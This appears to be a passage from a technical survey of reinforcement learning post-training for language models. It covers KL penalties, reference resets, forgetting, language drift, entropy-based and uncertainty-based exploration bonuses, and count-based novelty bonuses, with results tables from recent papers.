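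*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues for keeping a weak KL penalty. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, and it argues that the reasons for removing the penalty apply mainly to base models without such preparation. It set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.0001. At that value, the optimal policy puts almost all probability on correct responses, so the penalty has only a mild effect during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also found a KL penalty useful. In small models trained from scratch with sparse rewards, GRPO without the penalty got worse as training went on. But this penalty measured distance from the policy that had produced the current batch, so it limited the size of updates and did not preserve earlier abilities.

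As NVIDIA's runs continued, the KL term came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. To counter this, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state when validation scores fell or stopped improving. One of these reference resets restored coding performance after a sharp decline.

Resetting the reference policy allows a large total change even under a strong penalty. In the example with β = 0.1, perfect optimisation raises a response's probability from one in a million to 2.2%. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference, a second round raises it to 99.8%. Halving β with the original reference would lead to the same optimum, so any advantage of resets must come from how training reaches it. In an RLHF experiment, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)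 found that weakening the penalty in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and that resets worked better still.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can suppress a response that the base model already produces. It constructs a problem with one prompt for which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. Plain policy-gradient training still takes exponentially many steps to come close to the maximum reward, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. Training first shifts probability to responses that are good but not the best. The average reward rises, but the best response becomes so rare that its gradient almost vanishes. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy starts to counteract this shift only after most of it has happened. With regular resets, each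 round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the best response likely enough to be sampled.

The example depends on partial credit. With one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one cannot rise while the other falls. The result therefore applies more directly to graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, than to right-or-wrong answers. The guarantee for resets assumes a simplified model with fixed internal features. The theory also leaves out a drawback of resets. Once the reference is a recent copy of the policy, nothing pulls the policy back towards abilities that the copy had already lost.

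### Forgetting what the verifier does not test

A mathematics verifier checks only answers to mathematics problems, so if an update makes the model worse at translation or at following instructions, the rewards stay the same and training continues. Novelty bonuses can add to this damage, as a later section describes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model a new task with little damage to its existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty, yet their scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy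 only with substantial forgetting. A robot-control model showed the same contrast.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this one number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the changes to the model's weights was a much weaker predictor.

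To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives. Two used the model's own samples and two used answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also penalised wrong answers. Training on the model's own samples reduced forgetting whether or not the objective penalised wrong answers. Such training reweights responses that the policy already gives, while training on outside answers can move it arbitrarily far from the base model. In the image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to the base model's own predictions. Reinforcement learning keeps the policy near the base model because the policy learns only from what it already produces, which protects existing behaviour but also limits exploration.

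Later work supports the idea that training on the model's own samples limits forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a model forgot severely when trained only on samples from its initial version, but that drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to limit this. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on a sequence of tasks and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a great deal after switching to supervised fine-tuning. An explicit KL penalty seems to matter less. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed the penalty from two methods without a large drop in performance.

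The KL explanation is less secure. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model forgot less after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even though it had moved further from the base model in KL. It had kept more of the attention heads that the base model used for the task. However, they measured KL on benchmarks for old abilities, while the rule in *RL's Razor* uses KL measured on prompts from the new task. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the fine-tuned model. The result is evidence against KL as a general measure of forgetting, but it does not directly test the original rule.

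### Forgetting the training problems themselves

A policy can also lose solutions to problems it trains on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the gains and losses that an average score combines. For each test problem, they record the best success rate so far. The rise from the starting rate to that best is the attained gain, and the drop from the best to the current rate is the unrecovered loss. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, standard GRPO gained 28.2 points and then lost 17.5 of them.

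Part of the cause is the order of the training examples. A changing policy succeeds on different problems at different times, so it trains on some for a while and then stops. Shen and colleagues saved the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six settings.

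The proposed remedy is replay, which adds a small term to the training objective to raise the probability of stored correct responses, favouring problems on which the policy recently did poorly. In the mathematics run, unrecovered loss fell to 4.5 points, pass@1 rose from 34.4 to 41.3 and pass@64 rose from 68.8 to 75.5. Attained gain also fell, from 28.2 to 22.1, so the model learned less that was new. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, however, replay increased new learning. With standard training, the model forgot early solutions, stopped sampling correct answers and stalled at 31.8% accuracy, while the run with replay reached 58.6%.

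A KL penalty towards the base model protects only what the base model could already do, so it cannot substitute for replay. It preserved most of the coding model's pass@64, which was nearly at its maximum from the start. In mathematics, where the base model had more left to learn, the penalty allowed more forgetting than replay did.

### What random rewards do to the simple trade-off

Two earlier findings do not fit a single scale that runs from exploration to exploitation and is measured by policy entropy, although all the methods above seem to fit it. Some models became more accurate when their rewards were random, which discourages exploitation because the reward no longer identifies good responses. Others became more accurate when training directly minimised entropy, which discourages exploration. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues set out to reconcile the two findings.

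Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the reward for each response decided by a coin flip. Under the covariance rule from the previous section, entropy should not change here, because the advantages are unrelated to the probabilities. But entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The model's accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. However, a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved even with clipping, so accuracy could rise whether entropy rose or fell. When trained on harder problems, the Qwen model made no real progress, while two stronger models improved.

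Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. If n of G responses are correct, mislabelling reduces the total credit for the correct ones by an average of n(G − n)/G. The reduction is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But these amounts equal the credit the correct responses would have received from accurate rewards, so coin-flip rewards leave them with zero net credit on average in both cases. The formula therefore helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but does not by itself explain why they improve.

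Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no fixed causal effect on accuracy. A model that is already more likely to answer correctly can score higher by concentrating probability on those answers, without discovering new ones. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation still applies to problems the model fails, but neither entropy nor a higher pass@1 score measures how well a method handles it.

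### Limiting language drift also limits reward

Developers may also want to protect the readability of a model's reasoning, since people use it to monitor the model. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from human language, covering both the reasoning and the final answer. They prove that supervised fine-tuning sets an upper bound on drift but RLVR does not, because its reward depends only on the answer. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

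The second theorem counts confidence in the answer as drift, so its result is less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose human text gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A policy that is right 99% of the time has a drift of 1.61 nats from its answers alone, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has 2.76. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even if every sentence of the reasoning stays ordinary. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit on drift would reduce reward, and Sullivan and Koller did not test it experimentally.

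Their experiments instead tested when reasoning becomes harder to follow. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, then asked other small models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems at first, and their reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and showed almost no difference. This fits their hypothesis that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour, although three small models and one dataset are weak evidence. To show that keeping reasoning readable can lower reward, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance.

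## Uncertainty as a signal for exploration

Clipping and KL penalties limit how far a policy moves, but they do not steer it towards any particular untried response. One common way to steer it is to reward uncertainty, because the policy may still have something to learn where its next output is uncertain. "Uncertainty" can mean several quantities, most of which measure how widely the policy spreads its probability. That spread can stay wide even where there is nothing left to learn.

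### Entropy, surprisal, perplexity and disagreement

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) | one position in the text, whichever token the policy picks |
| Surprisal | s = −log π(a) | the token a that the policy picked |
| Perplexity | exp( average surprisal over the response ) | a whole response |
| Value disagreement | standard deviation of V_1, …, V_K | K separate predictions of the reward for a partial response |

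In the 90/10 choice described earlier, the surprisal is 0.105 nats for the common token and 2.303 nats for the rare one. Entropy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each token occurs, which gives 0.325 nats. Perplexity extends surprisal to a whole response. A perplexity of 2 means that the policy was as uncertain, on average, as if it had chosen between two equally likely tokens at every step.

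Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and the first three quantities do not isolate it. A policy may split its probability evenly between "so" and "thus" because both are fine, or between two lemmas because it has not learned which one works. The entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, argue that no signal from a single network can tell these cases apart, and that doing so requires several separately adapted models. They measure the disagreement among K models at a given position as

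MI = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K entropies

This is the mutual information (MI) between the next token and the choice of model. If two models both give "so" and "thus" equal probability, MI is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If one model splits 90/10 and the other 10/90, their average is still 50/50, but MI is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Disagreement among value estimates works similarly. With enough data, all the estimates settle on the same average reward, even if the reward still varies between attempts.

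Disagreement also misses part of the epistemic uncertainty, because models with the same gap in their knowledge can make the same mistake. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes a visible portion, which appears as disagreement, from an invisible one. Across many open models, disagreement shrank with the number of parameters N roughly as N^−γ, with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in N would thus reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible portion shrank faster, so disagreement captures a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty in larger models.

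### Adding entropy to the objective

The oldest way to use entropy is to add it to the training objective:

J = J_reward + β × (average token entropy)

The coefficient β, which sets the strength of the bonus, is hard to choose. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with two values. With β = 0.001, the bonus barely slowed the fall in entropy. With β = 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40 and the model wrote mostly meaningless text.

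The size of the vocabulary helps explain this. Suppose only two tokens make sense at some position. Splitting the probability evenly between them gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. Spreading a tenth of that probability evenly over 100,000 meaningless tokens raises the entropy to 2.10 nats. Training can therefore increase the entropy bonus much more by making the text worse than by balancing the two sensible options. The problem is worse in long responses. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token response has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no nonsense, and each bad token makes the next position less predictable.

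The best coefficient also depends on the task. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. A stronger bonus raised accuracy on the hard set and lowered it on the easy one, but a coefficient of 0.1 hurt results on both.

A bonus that improves accuracy can still reduce the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bonus with β = 0.01 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 45.5 to 47.8, but pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 59.8 to 50.1. Entropy began to grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps.

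### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide how strongly to reinforce each token. They add a term to the token's advantage A:

A_shaped = A + min( α × H, |A| / κ )

They set κ to 2, and α to 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO. The optimiser treats H as a constant, so it cannot increase the bonus by raising entropy. The cap |A| / κ limits the term to half the size of the original advantage, so it can never make a negative advantage positive. With A = 1 and α = 0.4, a token at a position with an entropy of 0.05 gets an advantage of 1.02, and one at a position with an entropy of 2 gets 1.5. With A = −1, the second token gets −0.5, so the update penalises mistakes less where the policy was uncertain. The cap also makes the term zero when A is zero, so the method adds nothing when every rollout in a group fails.

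The method rewards decisions made under uncertainty, and reinforcing them makes the policy more certain. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 with the extra term and 0.34 without it. Even so, the model wrote longer responses and checked its own work more often. The table gives results for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Model and training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
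|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, untrained | 5.2 | 66.7 | 2.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 11.9 | 46.7 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 12.6 | 56.7 | 11.8 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 14.2 | 46.7 | 7.9 | 43.3 |
| PPO with entropy term | 16.8 | 50.0 | 11.7 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics model, untrained | 10.7 | 70.0 | 4.4 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 30.9 | 83.3 | 16.3 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 33.7 | 80.0 | 17.6 | 63.6 |

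Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points in pass@256 is one problem. The one loss in the table and two of the gains are this size. Even with the entropy term, the general model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts after training than before.

Other teams did not reliably reproduce the advantage. When Jiang and colleagues ran the method on the mathematics model, average accuracy was 43.5, compared with 44.2 for their baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that the method lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.9 to 40.7. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was almost unchanged, but pass@32 fell from 66.0 to 63.6.

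### Restricting training to uncertain tokens

Entropy is very unevenly distributed within a response. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672. Tokens such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take a new direction, had the highest average entropy. Word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

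They then trained models with DAPO but updated the policy only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. The gains were about 5 points on each test with 14 billion parameters, and the two methods performed about equally with 8 billion. Training only on the other 80% of tokens worked badly. The method uses uncertainty to find the decisions that matter, but the reward comes from the verifier and includes no bonus for uncertainty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on model size. When Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered average accuracy slightly, from 44.2 to 43.3.

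Jiang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, applies an entropy bonus selectively. At each position, it keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, rescales them to sum to one and computes the entropy of that set. Spreading probability over meaningless tokens then earns nothing. The method also counts only the positions with the highest entropy in each response. Finally, it replaces the instruction to maximise entropy with a penalty for leaving a target:

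β × ( average entropy of the selected tokens − H_a )²

The target H_a is the value of the same average at the start of training. On five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN reached an average accuracy of 46.1, compared with 44.5 for a plain entropy bonus. With a majority vote over many answers, the difference was larger, at 54.6 against 49.2. The target mattered most, because without it entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001, and accuracy fell to 30.6. With the target but neither kind of selection, accuracy was 43.6.

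### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

An entropy bonus is the same whichever token the policy picks, so it cannot distinguish confident mistakes from unusual successes. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which takes one signal from the policy, or actor, and another from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

The actor's signal is the average surprisal of the whole response, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

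B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token t)

where T is the number of tokens. The method adds it to the reward r as

r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × B )

The scaling factor α and the cap |r| / κ work as they do in Cheng and colleagues' formula. The weight ω decreases during training, so the bonus matters most at the start.

For example, take rewards of +1 and −1 with ω = 1, α = 1 and κ = 2, and a group with four rollouts:

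| Rollout | Average surprisal | Reward with bonus | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.84 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.14 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.14 |
| Wrong, unsure | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.84 |

The update reinforces unusual successes most strongly and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus has this effect on the policy's relative probabilities.

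If wrong answers earn 0 instead of −1, the formula's cap is zero for every failure, so confident mistakes get no extra penalty. The cap preserves the sign of each reward, but GRPO then compares rewards within the group. If every rollout is wrong, the unsure ones score above the average and receive positive advantages, so the update makes unfamiliar wrong answers more likely. The method avoids this only if training skips all-wrong groups, as *DAPO* does. Cheng and colleagues' term avoids the problem because it is added after the comparison.

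The critic's signal is the disagreement among K outputs, or heads, that share a network and predict the reward for a partial response. Each head trains on a random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the K predictions, and it is added to the advantage with a similar cap. It is large where the heads have seen little data. In a simplified model in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement estimates the bonus used by classical count-based methods. In their experiments, disagreement fell steadily during training and was smaller on the training problems than on new ones, as expected of a count-based bonus.

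They tested both signals on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 50.6 |
| PPO | 46.5 |
| PPO with 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO with 8 heads | 48.1 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6 |

The perplexity bonus raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9 to 48.5. It also preserved the gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers. That gap disappeared under plain GRPO, much as Jin and colleagues had found. The gain in accuracy depended on reducing the bonus over time, since a constant weight left average accuracy at 48.2.

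The results for the critic are less clear. Two heads gave almost no improvement, and going from four to sixteen added only 0.1 points. *CDE* also reports that training each head on half of the data instead of all of it made little difference. When all heads train on the same data, their disagreement cannot come from differences in training data, so the link to classical counts is looser in practice than in the theorem.

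### Disagreement among several policies

The mutual-information formula at the start of this section applies the same idea to the policy itself. Running five full models would take a lot of compute, so Riaz and colleagues attached five small trainable adapters to one frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Each adapter generated a fifth of the rollouts, and all five then scored every rollout. The adapters nearly always agree on brackets and keywords, so the bonus for a rollout was its average disagreement over only the 7% of tokens where they disagreed most.

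Disagreement can disappear even when the policy still has much to learn. The adapters all trained on the same rollouts and rewards and became nearly identical within two or three passes, so the bonus no longer carried any information. To prevent this, Riaz and colleagues added a term that pushes each adapter to respond to different features of the input.

They tested the method on four open-ended optimisation problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, where only the best solution matters. The best score improved on three of the four. Entropy over families of algorithms, a measure of the variety of solutions, averaged 1.42 bits, compared with 0.65 for the baseline. These are small experiments in which the model trains on the problem it is trying to solve, so they do not show that the signal would help in an ordinary RLVR run.

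### Why more uncertainty can mean less exploration

Entropy does not distinguish variety among correct solutions from variety among mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the two. For a deterministic verifier, the entropy of whole responses splits exactly into three parts:

H(response) = H(outcome) + p × H(correct responses) + (1 − p) × H(wrong responses)

where p is the chance of success. Suppose a policy gives one correct response half the time and one wrong response otherwise. Its entropy is 0.693 nats. If it spreads the wrong half evenly over 100 different mistakes, entropy rises to about 3.0, but the policy solves no more problems and finds no new solutions.

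Rewarding surprisal can also favour unusual wording over unusual ideas. A solution full of rare synonyms has a higher perplexity than the same argument in plain words, so it earns a larger perplexity bonus. The verifier cannot correct this, since both versions reach the right answer. Dai and colleagues cap their bonus partly because an uncapped one could lead the policy to write surprising but poor text.

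Too much entropy can also stall learning. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using DAPO with clip-higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. The high-entropy tokens included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at step 20, but formulaic ones such as "so" and "let" dominated by step 80. The policy's token choices had thus become less predictable while its reasoning became more uniform.

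Most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages, which fits the earlier finding that penalising likely tokens raises entropy. Lowering the upper clipping limit did not remove the plateau. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.6 with a limit of 0.26 and 32.3 with 0.20.

Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the baseline, which had been the group's average reward, with a quantile. When rewards are 0 or 1, this quantile is also always 0 or 1. With their setting of K = 0.4, the baseline is 0 when at most 60% of the rollouts succeed, so only the successes produce an update. Above 60%, the baseline is 1 and only the failures produce an update. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets an advantage of about +3.02 and the failures get zero. With seven successes, the failure gets about −3.02 and the successes get zero. About 80% of responses had no effect on the policy with this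 baseline. Pass@1 improved for several models and pass@16 stayed about the same, so the change made training more stable without clearly widening the range of problems the models could solve.

### Holding entropy at a target

Since both very low and very high entropy cause trouble, several recent methods try to keep it within a range. The simplest adjust the coefficient of the entropy bonus to move entropy toward a target. Zhang and colleagues set the target to a fixed fraction of the entropy at the start of training, because starting values vary widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. The coefficient rises by a small step when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it, but never below zero.

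The method also gives harder problems a larger bonus. If g is the share of rollouts that solve a problem and ρ is a cut-off, the bonus coefficient is proportional to (ρ − g)/ρ, and it is zero for problems solved more often than the cut-off. With ρ = 0.5, a problem that one of eight rollouts solves gets 75% of the full coefficient. Wu and colleagues take the opposite approach. They ignore failures on hard problems and reinforce the rare successes, so entropy on those problems rises less than under other baselines. Both methods raised accuracy over their own baselines, but no experiment here compares them directly.

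*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controls entropy by changing the weight of a few tokens. Whenever average entropy falls below 0.3, the method increases the advantages of the most surprising 10% of tokens in correct responses by a tenth. This small change is enough because updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it nearly cancel out. Without the 0.3 threshold, a 1% increase slowed the fall in entropy, an increase of 5% or more made entropy grow, and doubling the weights made training diverge. Moderate increases left entropy stable but too high, which held back learning.

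With the target, a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably for 5,000 steps and reached its highest accuracy at the end. Under an improved version of GRPO, entropy approached zero by step 1,000 and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time. Pass@32 on both AIME sets also stayed higher with the target throughout training. The method also improved the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by about 5 points, from 56.1 to 60.7.

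Xu and colleagues set no target level. For each batch, their method estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then makes the two totals equal. If U is the total increase and D the total decrease, it multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D = 3 and U = 1, then λ = 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. In their training run, λ averaged only 0.001, which supports Luo and colleagues' finding that small corrections are enough. Much of the improvement came from making one update per batch instead of eight, which raised accuracy from 45.5 to 50.1. Balancing the updates raised accuracy further to 52.4 and increased pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 61.3 to 62.4.

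| Method | What it controls | Model size | Average accuracy, baseline | Average accuracy, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | entropy of selected tokens, near its starting value | 7B | 44.2 | 46.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | entropy, at a fraction of its starting value | 4B | 43.9 | 51.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | entropy, at a fraction of its starting value | 8B | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | entropy, near 0.3 | 7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
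| Xu and colleagues | net change in entropy, near zero | 7B | 50.1 | 52.4 |

The benchmarks and baselines differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The gains are also smaller against stronger competitors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov scored 50.1 and 55.0 at the two model sizes, within a point of their method each time. The targets differ too, and Cheng and colleagues improved accuracy while entropy fell below that of their baseline. The evidence supports avoiding both extremes of entropy but does not identify a best level.

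Developers can apply the same control through other parts of the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one method that adjusts the advantage and another that adjusts the clipping limits, and reports gains on AIME and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps.

Whether a run is at risk from too little entropy or too much depends on the set-up. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs with two 4-billion-parameter models in which the reward suddenly collapsed. Entropy rose sharply at the same time in all four combinations of model and dataset. Discarding the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four runs stable. When the researchers also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, every run collapsed earlier than it had without any filter, in one case at about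 step 250 instead of step 500. They had chosen configurations that collapse, with four updates per batch, so the results do not show how common this failure is. But in runs like these, a bonus for higher entropy, which is meant to prevent collapse, would push the policy towards it.

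## Novelty as a signal for exploration

An uncertainty signal measures how unsure the policy is about what it is writing. A novelty signal compares an attempt with earlier ones and pays more for attempts that differ. The oldest version is a visit count. If an agent has been in a situation N times, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

bonus = 1 / √N

With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The error of an average over N noisy observations also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus falls at the same rate as the possible error in the agent's estimate of the reward. It plays the same role as the margin that an optimistic bandit algorithm adds to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried.

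Counting works well when an agent keeps returning to the same few situations. In larger problems, the agent visits most situations at most once, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. This problem is extreme for whole texts, because even when a policy's entropy has almost collapsed, to 0.1 nats per token, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about e^−100, or 4 in 10^44. The policy will practically never write the same response twice, so every response has N = 1 and earns the same bonus, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A useful count has to group responses by something coarser than their exact text, so that different responses can count as repeats.

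### Counting final answers

In mathematics, the final answer is an obvious choice, because a model gives few distinct answers to each problem. The bonus that Song and colleagues pay for giving answer a to problem x is

b(x, a) = min( 1, √(1 / N(x, a)) )

where N(x, a) is the number of times the training run has produced that answer to that problem. Mathematically equivalent answers count as the same one. The method multiplies b by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and adds it to the advantage.

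During training, the bonus worked as intended, and runs with it solved more of the training problems than plain GRPO did. The improvement did not carry over consistently to test problems. At each run's best checkpoint, pass@1 was lower with the bonus than without it in three of four combinations of model and training set.

Song and colleagues suspect that the classical bonus is a poor fit here because it rewards the policy for repeating known mistakes. A single check shows that an answer is wrong, but the policy still earns a bonus of 0.5 the fourth time it gives that answer. It therefore keeps practising the mistake, which may hurt its performance on new problems.

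To fix this, they subtract a constant b₀ from the bonus. With b₀ = 0.5, an answer with one visit earns +0.5, one with four visits earns 0 and one with sixteen earns −0.25. On an easier training set they used b₀ = 1, so a first visit earned 0 and every repeat earned a negative bonus. Another version subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the batch. The table gives test scores at the end of training on the harder set, averaged over competition problems and three runs.

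| Method | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Bonus minus batch average | 22.1 | 37.2 | 40.7 | 60.3 |
| Bonus minus constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats within the batch | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

The constant version had the highest pass@1 at the best checkpoint in all four combinations, beating GRPO by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The evidence on pass@32 is weaker because the Llama scores varied by up to three points between runs, and in one combination the constant version's best checkpoint had a lower pass@32 than GRPO's.

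Song and colleagues also collected 996 problems that the base Llama model failed to solve in all 512 attempts. The model solved more of them when trained with the bonus than when trained with GRPO, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve test scores with any method.

They also offer a theoretical argument for counting answers. In their model, each of K reasoning traces is an arm of a bandit, and each arm leads to one of m answers, with m much smaller than K. They prove that if s traces lead to the right answer and trying one trace gives no information about the others, the search can take on the order of K/s attempts, however small m is. The number of attempts depends on m instead of K only if the learner can generalise from one trace to others with the same answer. In that case, the reward lost over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm, grows no faster than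 √(m T log T). The argument for counting answers therefore depends on the assumption that the network generalises well in this way.

### Variety within a batch

A policy can score well on novelty over a whole run without producing any variety within a batch. For example, it could fill each batch with eight copies of whichever answer has the lowest count so far. Another policy could make every batch as varied as possible by giving the same eight distinct answers each time, without ever trying anything new.

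The method in the last row of the table rewards variety within the batch. Each rollout receives a penalty equal to the number of other rollouts with the same answer, divided by the batch size. If five of eight rollouts agree, each of the five receives −4/8 = −0.5, and a rollout with a unique answer receives no penalty. On problems the run had not yet solved, the penalty raised the number of distinct answers in a batch of eight from 4.8 to 5.4, whereas the run-wide count with a constant baseline left it at 4.9. Giving a bonus for unique answers instead of penalising repeats made no meaningful difference.

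Models trained with the batch penalty solved fewer training problems than those trained with the run-wide count, but they had the highest final pass@32 in three of the four combinations. Developers have more reason to use the batch penalty if they plan to sample many answers and check them, and the run-wide count if they want one reliable answer.

### The elliptical bonus on hidden states

Counting answers is impossible when almost every answer is different, as with proofs and most programs. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes text. They average the last layer's vectors over all the tokens of a response, which gives one vector φ per response. The novelty of a new response is

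bonus = φᵀ S⁻¹ φ, with S = λI + Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ

where the sum runs over the earlier responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The matrix S records how thoroughly earlier responses have covered each direction. The name "elliptical" refers to the shape formed by all vectors with the same bonus.

As an example in two dimensions, let λ = 1 and suppose that nine earlier responses all had the vector (1, 0). Then S has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A tenth response at (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/10 = 0.1, one at (0, 1) gets 1, and one halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), gets 0.55. A token-by-token version of the method takes the square root, which gives 0.32 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). Since 0.32 is 1/√10, the square-root form matches the bonus based on visit counts at the tenth visit, but it also gives an intermediate bonus to responses that partly overlap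 with earlier ones.

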